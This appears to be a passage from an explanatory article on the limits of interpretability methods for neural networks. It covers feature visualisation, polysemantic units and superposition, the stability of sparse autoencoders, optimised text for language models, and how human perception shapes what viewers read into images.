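A known limit on how fast the activation can change, called a Lipschitz constant (L), helps only when it is small. Suppose a unit has one input, and its activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If L = 1, the function must be a straight line, so all its values are known. If L = 1.5, the activation at 0.5 must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. From L = 2 upwards, the pair of functions in the proof satisfies the limit, so the guarantee disappears. The outputs of ordinary image classifiers can change very steeply, as adversarial examples show.

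The result for affine functions is perhaps the most surprising, because these are so simple. Consider two units that each look at an image of two pixels, x₁ and x₂:

- unit A: 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01
- unit B: 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99

Units A and B both reach their maximum of 1 when the left pixel (x₁) is white and the right pixel (x₂) is black, and both fall to 0 when the colours are swapped. Their visualisations are therefore identical. But when both pixels are white, A's activation is 0.99 and B's is 0.01, because A depends almost entirely on the left pixel and B on the right. This weakens the causal argument for optimised images, because some of what they contain may have raised the activation greatly and some hardly at all, and the image doesn't show which.

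A prior can help here. Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularisation could make affine units predictable from their visualisations. Suppose the search subtracts λ times the squared distance of each pixel from mid-grey. For a pixel with weight w, the best value differs from mid-grey by w/(2λ), provided that value is within the permitted range. The right-hand pixel in unit A's image would stay almost grey, and a viewer could see that it hardly matters. Real units in deep layers are far from affine over the whole space of images, so a penalty would not reveal their weights as clearly.

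### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorems rule out a guarantee, but they do not show that the units in a typical trained network are unpredictable. A "no" in the table means that for nearly every unit, another unit with the same extremes would mislead the decoder, but that other unit may not occur in any network that anyone has trained. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people predicted units' responses correctly 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

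Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction. They argue that a viewer's habits may suit the units in an experiment but would mislead the viewer about other units of the same class, and that nobody knows how to tell in advance which kind of unit is on the screen. This is mathematically correct, but the viewer would be misled only if the network contained such units. If training on photographs rarely produced them, a person could interpret every unit in a network and be right nearly every time.

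It is an open question whether training produces such functions. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not contrived ones that training would be unlikely to find. They also accept that some functions may be much more likely than others, depending on the data. Working out how likely would require knowing what distribution of networks training produces, which learning theory is far from providing.

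Their theory does suggest that simpler units should be easier to interpret, and they tested this on 84 units of Inception V1. They started activation maximisation from photographs that already activated the unit strongly and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. They reasoned that a straighter path indicates a more linear unit. They then compared these angles with scores from an earlier experiment on how well people could predict the same units' responses. Over the first few steps, units with straighter paths had better scores (a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score). The relation weakened when they included all 512 steps, and a different measure, the distance of the path from a straight line, showed no relation (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which seems right given these mixed results.

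Not knowing what a unit does below its peak would matter less if the network made little use of those weaker activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) offers a way to measure this. The method sets the neuron's activation to zero for each input in turn, records how much worse the network's predictions get, and calculates what share of the total decline comes from the inputs that activate the neuron most. The top 1% of inputs would account for 1% of the decline if all inputs mattered equally, and for nearly all of it if only the peak mattered.

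*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a related experiment that masked activations by range. Masking the highest activations changed the network's predictions about as much as masking lower ones, which suggests that the network does not recognise things only by the highest activations. This supports the argument in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) that methods of labelling neurons give a partial view because they usually consider only about the top 0.5% of activations. That paper also introduced the algorithm behind the experiment. The weaker activations may not be very specific, though. For some ranges, the algorithm's labels were mostly combinations of colours and backgrounds, such as "sky or blue", and were the same for most neurons. A visualisation may therefore show much of what is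 distinctive about a unit but leave out a good part of its effect on the network.

### Does the network treat the images like photographs?

Geirhos and colleagues showed that people can build networks whose visualisations are unrelated to their behaviour on photographs. That leaves open whether anything similar happens in networks nobody has tampered with. The researchers reasoned that if a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network handles photographs of cats, the network should process the visualisation and the photographs in much the same way. A visualisation that activates the "cat" unit but produces quite different activations in earlier layers would be a poor guide to how photographs of cats activate that unit.

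The researchers ran this check on an unmodified Inception V1, using the 2017 visualisation method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They chose units in the last layer because each one stands for a category, so its correct interpretation is known. They picked ten categories at random and made ten visualisations for each. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, which the network was not trained on, and they left out any that it misclassified.

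For every layer, they compared the activations that two images produced. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which puts all the values in the layer in order for each image and calculates how closely the two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They made three kinds of comparison:

- photographs of the same category, such as two cats
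- photographs of different categories, such as a cat and an aeroplane
- a visualisation and a photograph of the same category.

Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used samples. They then rescaled the results for each layer:

scaled similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs, s_diff is the average between photographs of different categories, and s_same is the average between photographs of the same category. A score of 0 means the visualisation resembles cat photographs no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does, and a score of 1 means it resembles them as much as another cat photograph does. If s_vis were 0.22, s_diff 0.20 and s_same 0.40, the score would be 0.02/0.20, or 0.1.

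The scores stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the visualisations "do not explain how neural networks process natural images".

The rise near the end is weak evidence for the visualisations, because the search was for images that activate a unit in the last layer, and the layers just before it would almost certainly show some resemblance. Low scores in the earliest layers are not very damaging, as Geirhos and colleagues accept, since a good visualisation may well differ from a photograph in fine detail. The problem is the middle layers, which are associated in the 2017 captions with patterns and parts of objects. A picture of a cat that explained the network's behaviour should activate these layers much as real cats do.

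The network may process any unfamiliar kind of image differently. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation with two further sets of photographs: ImageNet-V2, which has the same categories as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for networks, and NINCO, which contains only things outside ImageNet's categories. Except in the last few layers, same-category photographs in both sets still resembled one another much more than the visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary shift in the data is therefore not enough to explain the result. But visualisations differ more from photographs than photographs do from one another, so sketches or paintings of cats would have made a more demanding comparison. If these also scored near 0 in the middle layers while people and the network both recognised the cats, a low score would be weaker evidence that a picture is uninformative.

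Layout may also lower the scores. The correlation covers every value in a layer, and each channel has a separate value at each position. If the same eye detector responds at the top left of one image and the bottom right of another, the correlation doesn't count this as a match, even though the images share a feature. Photographs often have their subject near the middle, whereas the 2017 recipe tends to scatter pieces of the subject across the frame. Some of the gap could therefore reflect where the features are rather than which features are present. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would help separate these explanations.

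The check doesn't test whether people interpret a picture correctly, and either result can mislead on that question. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A visualisation with realistic cows on grass would pass, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. A picture may also fail because it activates a unit by an unusual route through the network, yet still show a viewer what the unit detects. The evidence comes from one network, one method and ten output categories, and doesn't cover hidden units, which people most need visualisations to understand. Geirhos and colleagues say the results might differ for other networks.

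### Newer methods

The clearest application of the check to a newer method is in *Feature Accentuation* (2024). The method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of random noise and searches for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where a(x) is the unit's activation and h(x) is the list of activations in some earlier layer. The penalty keeps the network's processing of the new image close to its processing of the photograph. At each step, the method also applies the same random crops and noise to both images.

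The researchers used Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves instead of their order. Conventional visualisations again did poorly in most layers. The accentuated images correlated with photographs of their category more strongly than those photographs correlated with one another, and the researchers call such images "super-natural". This would happen if the method strengthens what the photographs of a category have in common. The image would then move towards the middle of the group, and an image in the middle is closer to the members on average than they are to each other.

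Moderate values of the penalty strength λ gave the best results. With λ at zero, the images drifted towards conventional visualisations. With a very large λ, they matched natural images well in early layers but less well in later ones. A good score was to be expected, however, because the penalty rewards similarity to a real photograph's activations in an earlier layer, which is close to what the check measures.

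A high score didn't rule out a false reading either. "School bus" was among the categories that a photograph of an iguana suppressed most. Yet when the researchers accentuated "school bus" in the photograph, the image changed substantially, and a viewer might have concluded that the network detected something like a bus in the iguana. The researchers recommend showing the changes only where a separate method finds that the original photograph contributed to the activation. Starting from a photograph also means that the explanation covers what the unit responds to in that picture, rather than in general.

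Görgün and colleagues instead report two related tests of VITAL, which matches the activations of synthetic images to those of photographs. They gave each visualisation of a category back to the network it came from. ResNet50 assigned only 21% of the images made with the 2017 recipe to the intended category, compared with 99.9% of VITAL's. An image can strongly activate the unit for its own category and still fail this test if it activates another category's unit more. They also mapped the activations in the next-to-last layer for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five separate clusters. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters, while the images from the 2017 recipe all fell on a single point away from the photographs.

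DeepInversion, an earlier method, also uses statistics of the network's activations. Its images fell into the correct clusters too, and ResNet50 classified all of them correctly, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to recognise a dog in them. An image can therefore be close to photographs in the network's representation and still be no use to a person.

VITAL would not necessarily pass the check of Geirhos and colleagues, because it matches values by rank and discards their positions, while the check compares values position by position. The clusters on the map concern only one late layer, where even the 2017 images had higher scores in Inception V1. VITAL has not yet been measured in the middle layers.

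The diffusion method of Zhou and colleagues responds more directly to the argument about peaks, because it replaces the single best image with a range of images. Their formula, q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x)), can be turned round:

s(x) = (1/β) · log(q(x)/p(x)) + constant

Anyone who knew both distributions exactly could therefore work out the unit's activation for every natural image, up to a constant. The maximum alone is not enough for this. However, a viewer sees only a few samples from q and cannot work out probabilities from them. The samples show more of the unit's range than one extreme image does, but they still don't determine its activation for every natural image.

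### How Geirhos and colleagues would use the images

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them. They ask anyone who proposes a new method to run their check on it. They also say that outside auditors, such as regulators, should not rely on visualisations of a network that someone else trained, because its makers could have manipulated them. In the longer run, they think researchers could either abandon activation maximisation for something quite different or design networks whose units have a known, simpler structure, for instance by making them more linear.

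They also advise always combining visualisations with other evidence, including dataset examples. The theorems extend to dataset examples too, even though these pass the check automatically because they are photographs. Two functions can have the same ten highest points and still differ greatly, even close to those points. Other researchers have shown that people can manipulate dataset examples as well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that dataset examples give only correlational explanations and often yield a plausible story even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

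Using both kinds of image is still worthwhile because they have different weaknesses. But both usually come from the top of the unit's activation range. A viewer would need to see a picture half full of fur, and the activation it produced, to tell the late unit from the early one.

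## Units that respond to several unrelated things

The late and early units both respond only to fur, but many real units respond strongly to several kinds of image. A visualisation of such a unit can therefore be sharp and accurate but show only part of what activates it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warn in *Feature Visualization* that even a genuine example may show only one "facet" of a feature.

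Unit 143 is a mild case. It looked like a dog's-head detector until varied images suggested that it responds to fur. Unit 9 in layer mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball that look quite different. Someone who saw only one image of either unit would interpret it too narrowly, but a broader description would cover all its images. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e has no such description, because its varied images show cats, foxes and cars.

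### The diversity term

To make the images in a set differ, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert add a diversity term to the search. Their measure of difference comes from style transfer, a technique for repainting a photograph in the style of an artwork. For each image, the code builds a table G with one row and one column for every channel in a layer. The entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ (activation of i) × (activation of j), summed over all positions

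so it is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The code then writes each table out as one long list and compares the lists for every pair of images a and b:

C = − Σ (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and smaller otherwise. The search maximises C together with the unit's activation.

Suppose the layer has only a fur channel and an eye channel, and each image has only two positions. An image with fur at both positions and an eye at one gives the list (2, 1, 1, 1). An image with fur at both positions and no eye gives (2, 0, 0, 0). Their similarity is 0.76, whereas two identical images would score 1. If both images start with an eye, the search can improve C by removing the eye from one of them, and a viewer learns that the unit doesn't need it. But if both start with only fur, the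 search can improve C just as much by adding an eye to one, even if the unit ignores eyes. This probably explains why unrelated things sometimes appear in varied visualisations.

The images may also differ in unnatural ways. For unit 9, a viewer might want one image of footballs and another of golf balls, but the formula does not favour that division. An older method groups the activations of training photographs into clusters and generates an image for the centre of each cluster. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think such methods separate facets more naturally but may reveal less about how the network behaves on different data.

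The formula also does not ensure that the images cover every facet. When Olah and colleagues described unit 55 again in 2020, they listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, a slightly different list from the one in 2017.

### Superposition

Olah and colleagues call a neuron that responds to several unrelated inputs polysemantic. Visualisations of unit 55 show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so they argue that the unit doesn't detect some subtle property that cats and cars share. Someone who knew everything the unit responds to could still predict its activation on new photographs. But one image doesn't show all of those things, and the activation alone doesn't show which of them is in the photograph. Connections between such neurons are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single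 weight between them represents 25 possible connections.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites reports of such neurons in vision models from 2016 onwards. A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in very small networks. Their model compresses a list of features x into fewer units h and then tries to recover it:

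h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. With five features and two units, the trained model stored only the two most important features if all five were usually present. When the features were rare, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. The overlap has a cost, since one active feature looks like weak activity in others, but rare features seldom get in each other's way. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

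An invented example with three features in two units shows how superposition affects a visualisation. Each object in an image adds a fixed amount to each unit, and a unit's value can be negative. The last three columns give the responses of three directions. The cat direction's response, for instance, is 0.77 times unit 1 plus 0.64 times unit 2, or zero if that sum is negative.

| Objects in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat direction | Car direction | Ball direction |
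|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.77 | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.94 | 0.34 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | 0.17 | −0.98 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | −0.17 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the frame has room for only one object, maximising unit 2 produces a cat. A viewer would call the unit a cat detector, although a car alone activates it more than half as much as a cat does. With room for two objects, maximising the unit produces a cat and a car, and the viewer might think it detects cats in cars. Neither picture contains a ball, which affects unit 2 more than anything else. A photograph of a cat beside a ball lowers the unit's activation to −0.34, so a viewer who expected it to respond to the cat would be wrong.

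Maximising the cat direction produces a picture of only a cat, because cars and balls both reduce the response. The direction is also exactly right when an image contains one object. With two objects, the responses fall to half strength, and with all three, they cancel out, so superposition works only if features rarely occur together.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. If the network stored only cats and cars, it could represent them across two units as the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere, but unit 1 responds equally to both. Elhage and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect features to line up with single units unless the architecture singles those units out, for example by applying ReLU to each one separately. With or without superposition, an image of the feature's direction would be more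 informative than an image of the unit, but researchers have to find that direction first.

### How sparse autoencoders look for directions

A sparse autoencoder learns directions from another network's activations, without labels. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a widely used version called TopK:

1. Researchers run many images through the original network and record the activations x at one layer. In a vision transformer, every patch of an image has its own list of activations.
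2. An encoder turns each list into scores for a larger number of candidate features, often several times the number of units.
3. The autoencoder keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. A decoder, which holds one direction for each feature, multiplies the directions by the remaining scores and adds them up to rebuild the original activations.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.

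The scores are z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), and the rebuilt activations are x̂ = W_dec z + b. Researchers can then collect the images that most activate each feature, or run activation maximisation on the feature's direction instead of on a unit.

In the example above, an ideal autoencoder would find the three features and turn the activations (0.77, 0.64) into the scores (1, 0, 0). But training only rewards rebuilding the activations accurately from few features, not finding features that each have one meaning. Suppose that cats often sit in cars and that k is 1. A fourth direction at (−0.17, 0.98) would let the autoencoder rebuild the activations for that scene from a single feature, so training would favour a "cat in a car" feature even though it is not one of the network's three features.

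### Single units against learned directions

*Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find learned directions clearer than single units. It shares its first two authors with the 2026 comparison of six vision transformers. The researchers recruited 560 people for three online experiments and analysed responses from the 393 who passed a practice session and attention checks. Each of the 393 completed 40 trials, for a total of 15,720 responses.

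The researchers chose 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet50, a convolutional network. They used CRAFT instead of a sparse autoencoder to find directions. CRAFT approximates a table of activations A as the product ZDᵀ, where D holds the directions, Z holds their strengths in each image, and neither contains negative numbers. For each unit, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most, extracted ten directions from the layer's activations on them, and kept the direction that was strongest in the most photographs. This was meant to isolate one of the things the unit responded to, such as cats if it responded to both cats and cars.

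In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs on the right that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine on the left that hardly activated it. The participant had to choose which of two more photographs in the middle shared something with those on the right. One group was tested only on single units and the other only on directions. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
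|---|---|---|
| I: photographs | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: photographs from more similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: as in II, with some feature visualisations | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Directions did better in all three experiments, and each difference was statistically significant, though only just in Experiment I (p = 0.04). The advantage grew with depth. In the last of the network's four blocks of layers, it was 8.2 percentage points in Experiment I, 17.1 in II and 18.9 in III. A single set of photographs seems to mix several things most often when it comes from a deep unit.

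In earlier tests of this kind, participants could sometimes answer correctly without knowing what the unit detected. In one trial from Experiment I, the weakly activating photographs showed monkeys and so did one of the two choices, so a participant could rule out the monkey. This is especially likely with deep units, because they tend to respond to some categories and not at all to others. For Experiment II, the researchers therefore picked weakly activating photographs with the same category labels as the strongly activating ones or, where they found no exact match, labels from the same broader group. Accuracy for single units in the deepest block dropped sharply, but the overall gap between units and directions was not significantly wider than in Experiment I (p = 0.13). The researchers think they only partly removed the bias.

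In Experiment III, the one most relevant to feature visualisations, the researchers replaced four of the nine photographs on each side with images made by MACO, the method that fixes the strength of each wave in the image. Participants did significantly worse than in Experiment II. For single units in the deepest block, accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 80.2% in Experiment I. The result suggests that the four MACO images helped participants less than the four photographs they replaced. It doesn't show that adding visualisations to the full set of nine photographs would reduce accuracy.

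The advantage of directions depends partly on how the researchers chose them. Their original rule selected the direction that was most often the strongest over the unit's top 300 photographs. When they used 2,900 photographs instead, accuracy was 81%, which was not significantly better than for single units. They kept the original rule after analysing both versions further.

They also set each unit or direction to zero and measured how far the network's score for the image fell. Removing a direction lowered the score more than removing a unit did, except in the first block. This suggests that the network relies more on the directions, but a direction combines many units, so removing it may disturb more of the layer.

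Colin and colleagues call the task scores a loose proxy for interpretability, because a person can see that some photographs belong together without being able to say why. The experiments are good evidence that these directions produce more coherent sets of photographs than single units do, but weaker evidence that people who see the photographs understand the directions.

### Features active in a few patches

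*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers. The researchers then rated a mixture of autoencoder features and single neurons as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. Sixteen participants with no expertise in the field did the same. Both groups rated the features clearly higher than the neurons in every layer. The ratings show only whether people saw a pattern, as nobody checked the patterns against new images.

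Scores were lower in the middle layers than in the early and late layers. Some middle-layer features responded to things that took effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects. When the researchers sorted about 6,600 features by type, they still needed the categories "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable". Sparse autoencoders therefore reduce the mixing of meanings but do not remove it. Sorting features by their strongest activations may also miss a second meaning that appears only at weaker activations.

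Many early-layer features looked uninterpretable at first because the researchers were viewing whole images. These features are often active in only a few patches, sometimes just one. Photographs that activate an L-shaped corner detector might show a window, a book and a street sign, each with one small corner in the right place. A viewer naturally compares the objects and finds nothing in common. When the researchers also displayed the most active patch, they found the early features consistently interpretable.

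The corner detector, from the network's first layer, also responds only when the whole corner falls within one patch. The 2017 recipe for feature visualisation could hide this unusual dependence on position, because it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels before each step. That is the full width of a patch in two of the three networks, so a pattern that works only in one position on the grid would lose most of its advantage.

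### Whether a second training run finds the same directions

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and a different start can lead to different directions. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this by training the same autoencoder four times on the same activations. They paired each direction from one run with a direction from another to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarity. A score of 1 means the two runs found the same directions. TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, a vision transformer, scored 0.54.

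As a first approximation, the researchers take this to mean that about half the concepts reappear in a second run and the rest are new. But the average could also be near 0.5 if every direction had a rather poor match. In their own example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of 0.58 to its closest match in another.

One proposed remedy keeps every direction close to a weighted average of real activations. In practice, the average uses 32,000 cluster centres, and each direction can depart from it slightly. This raised the stability score to 0.93 and reconstructed the activations almost as accurately as before.

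The new method also did better on a test of whether each direction has one meaning. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object's presence could be detected from a single feature. On DINOv2, TopK scored 81% and the new method 94%. The 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because if all the objects appear equally often, always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time, depending on the size of the set.

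Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the gain in stability. In the published method, every run starts from the same cluster centres, so the directions may agree after training only because they have not moved far. They tested this by measuring the average distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between pairs of runs on DINOv2. The constrained autoencoders ended 0.24 apart, and ordinary ones with random starts ended 0.43 apart. Ordinary autoencoders that started from the same cluster centres ended only 0.07 apart, so runs with a shared start agreed more without the constraint than with it.

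Brzozowski and Chung also trained the constrained autoencoders from different random starts on a small language model. The runs became more alike during training, but about half as fast as runs of ordinary autoencoders. Their evidence on vision is narrow, because the DINOv2 test used only images of rabbits and one group of settings. They also leave open whether the constraint has other benefits, so the collage result may stand. Their figure of 0.43 for ordinary autoencoders corresponds to a similarity of 0.57, close to what Fel and colleagues found, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise describes the solutions as unstable in practice. The evidence that ordinary autoencoders are unstable is therefore stronger than the evidence that the constraint fixes this.

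A viewer can still interpret an unstable direction correctly, because it has a definite response to every image and someone who understands it can predict that response. Instability undermines the further claim that the direction is one of the network's own features, since another autoencoder training run might have divided the same activations differently. Before making that claim, a researcher can train a second autoencoder from a different random start and check whether a matching direction appears.

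## What the viewer adds to the image

Even when a direction responds to only one thing, somebody has to look at its picture and say what that thing is. Their answer depends on their visual system and habits as well as on the picture.

### Why pictures are easy to read

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same surface, so even a small patch can show something recognisable, such as an edge, some fur or the corner of an eye. People effortlessly group such patches into textures, parts and objects. Convolutional networks also start from small patches. Explainable Intelligent Systems notes that their lower layers can detect things in local regions, and that higher layers use this information to detect what the whole image depicts.

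This similarity is a good reason to expect that some units respond to things people can recognise. But even when viewers quickly find something in a picture and feel sure of what they found, the unit's function is easy to infer only if what they found is also what raised the activation.

Recordings from monkeys show that what people see in an image can differ from what a neuron responds to. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* studied "face cells", neurons known for responding to faces, in eight macaques. The monkeys saw 100 photographs of objects in which people see a face, and 100 photographs of the same kinds of object in which they don't. The researchers also cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, which kept the individual features but destroyed the face. The cells' responses depended more on the parts than on the face-like arrangement.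 Someone who looked only at the objects that excited these cells would notice the faces, and would probably overestimate how much the arrangement mattered.

Applying this result to artificial networks is an inference, but the eyes in the first picture of unit 143, the fur detector, raised a similar problem.

### Reading optimised text

Researchers have also applied activation maximisation to language models, where the viewer gets much less help. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A token can't change gradually the way a pixel's brightness can, so the search can't move in small steps. In the discussion below *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, one commenter proposed looking for text that is probable in ordinary language and strongly activates one part of the model. Someone replied that the discrete input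 was one of the problems.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, solved this by using the gradient only to suggest replacements. Their search starts with 12 random tokens. At each position, the gradient estimates which tokens would raise the activation if they were swapped in. The program tries many single swaps, measures the activation that each one actually produces, and keeps the best. It looks for the text t with the highest value of

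f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the activation and H(t) measures how unexpected the tokens are to a language model, on average, given the tokens before them. With λ at zero the result is gibberish, because sensible sentences make up a tiny share of all possible sequences. The best λ varies from feature to feature, so the program runs eight values at once and a person chooses among the results.

One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". The text that activated it most was "following column: Thedate*KKril%). example,". A reader can see at once that most of this text is meaningless, but a viewer might mistake the meaningless parts of an image for texture or background.

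Phrases about examples accounted for almost all of this neuron's activations above 5, but many other prompts produced activations up to 5. A second neuron was harder to interpret even at its strongest activations. It responded to words such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list numbers such as "1:" and to the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not easily say what these had in common.

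*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later methods still struggle to combine strong activation with fluent text. In one task, a program had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that a language model would be more likely to call the plan "rash". It produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which works because "rash" is also a medical term. A reader can figure this out, but it takes deliberate effort.

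*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) improved the search by starting from text to which the model assigns high probability and developing several groups of candidates separately. In a test on 486 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, this method reached a higher activation than the plain gradient-guided search for 70.4% of the features. Three raters then scored texts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples).

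For the plain search, texts with higher activations tended to get higher scores (a correlation of 0.645). A penalty on unexpected tokens made no significant difference to the scores. With images, by contrast, researchers usually had to give up activation to get something readable. The difference may be because unreadable text is often a sign that the search got stuck before it found the pattern. But the raters also saw dataset examples and an explanation of each feature that Cardoso and colleagues had written, and one of the raters was an author. The scores therefore show how well the texts fitted a known answer, but not whether a reader could have worked out the answer from the text alone.

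### A neuron with three apparent meanings

Real sentences are easier to read than optimised text, but people can misinterpret a neuron from them too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed easy to interpret. But in a set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date, and in a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

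To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, the sentences that most activated a random direction, or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences had been picked at random.

| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
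|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found far more patterns in the top sentences than in random sentences, so the patterns were not simply imaginary. But they found them just as often for random directions as for neurons, so seeing a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was special. The patterns also changed with the text collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across four collections.

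Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, and within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from the same neighbourhood and resemble one another. An annotator can describe this resemblance perfectly but still learn only about one small cluster of sentences.

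The average number of patterns an annotator reported per set ranged from 0.56 to 1.6. Personal habits may not explain the whole difference, because the annotators did not all judge the same sets, but the researchers suspect that some patterns came from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination".

Some words became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as a particular neuron's activation rose, so the study does not show that BERT's neurons are meaningless. But the researchers expect such consistent meanings to be hard to spot from the top ten sentences.

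They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice by drawing sentences from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Each set of top sentences came from at least two of these. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text.

Viewers of dataset photographs face the same risk if all the photographs come from ImageNet. Synthetic images avoid part of the problem, because the search that produces them isn't limited to one collection unless a learned generator restricts it.

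### Completing fragments

Habits of perception may lead a viewer to add something to an image. According to *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia*, people tend to complete fragments into coherent objects, which Gestalt psychologists call closure, and they separate a picture into an object and its background. Both contribute to pareidolia, the perception of familiar things in ambiguous patterns, such as faces in clouds.

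The 2017 recipe for feature visualisation often scatters pieces of an object across the frame, which gives viewers many chances to apply these habits. A viewer who sees two eyes, some fur and a dark patch between them may report a dog, although the image contains no whole dog. This is an inference, because the psychologists did not use feature visualisations. Reporting a dog implies that the arrangement of the pieces affects the activation, but the unit might respond just as strongly to the same pieces in any order.

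### Faces and letters in noise

People can also see something in an image that contains no fragments of it. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), Gosselin and Schyns showed observers white noise, in which the pixels vary at random. The observers firmly believed they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another.

The researchers used reverse correlation to find out what the observers had been looking for. In its simplest form, the method computes

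template = (average of the "yes" images) − (average of the "no" images)

If the answers had nothing to do with the images, both averages would approach the same even grey and the template would be blank. But if an observer tends to say "yes" when chance has made the pixels along an S-shaped path slightly darker, these small differences add up over many images and an S appears in the template. cogsci.nl describes a later experiment in which outlines of faces emerged from the answers of five participants. The participants supplied the idea of a face and responded to chance resemblances to it in the noise.

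*Seeing Jesus in toast* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2014) used a similar task to study what happens in the brain when people see faces that aren't there. According to National Geographic, 20 volunteers looked at hundreds of images of black, white and grey blobs. They had first practised on images with clear faces, and the researchers then told them that half of the new images contained faces that were hard to detect. HowStuffWorks' *Pareidolia* reports that the volunteers saw a face 34% of the time when there was only noise.

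According to the University of Toronto's account of the study, people can also be led to see either faces or letters, depending on what they expect. *No common factor for illusory percepts* describes a version of the task in which participants searched the same noise images for faces in one part and for letters in the other. The images therefore can't explain why a person reports a face in one part and a letter in the other.

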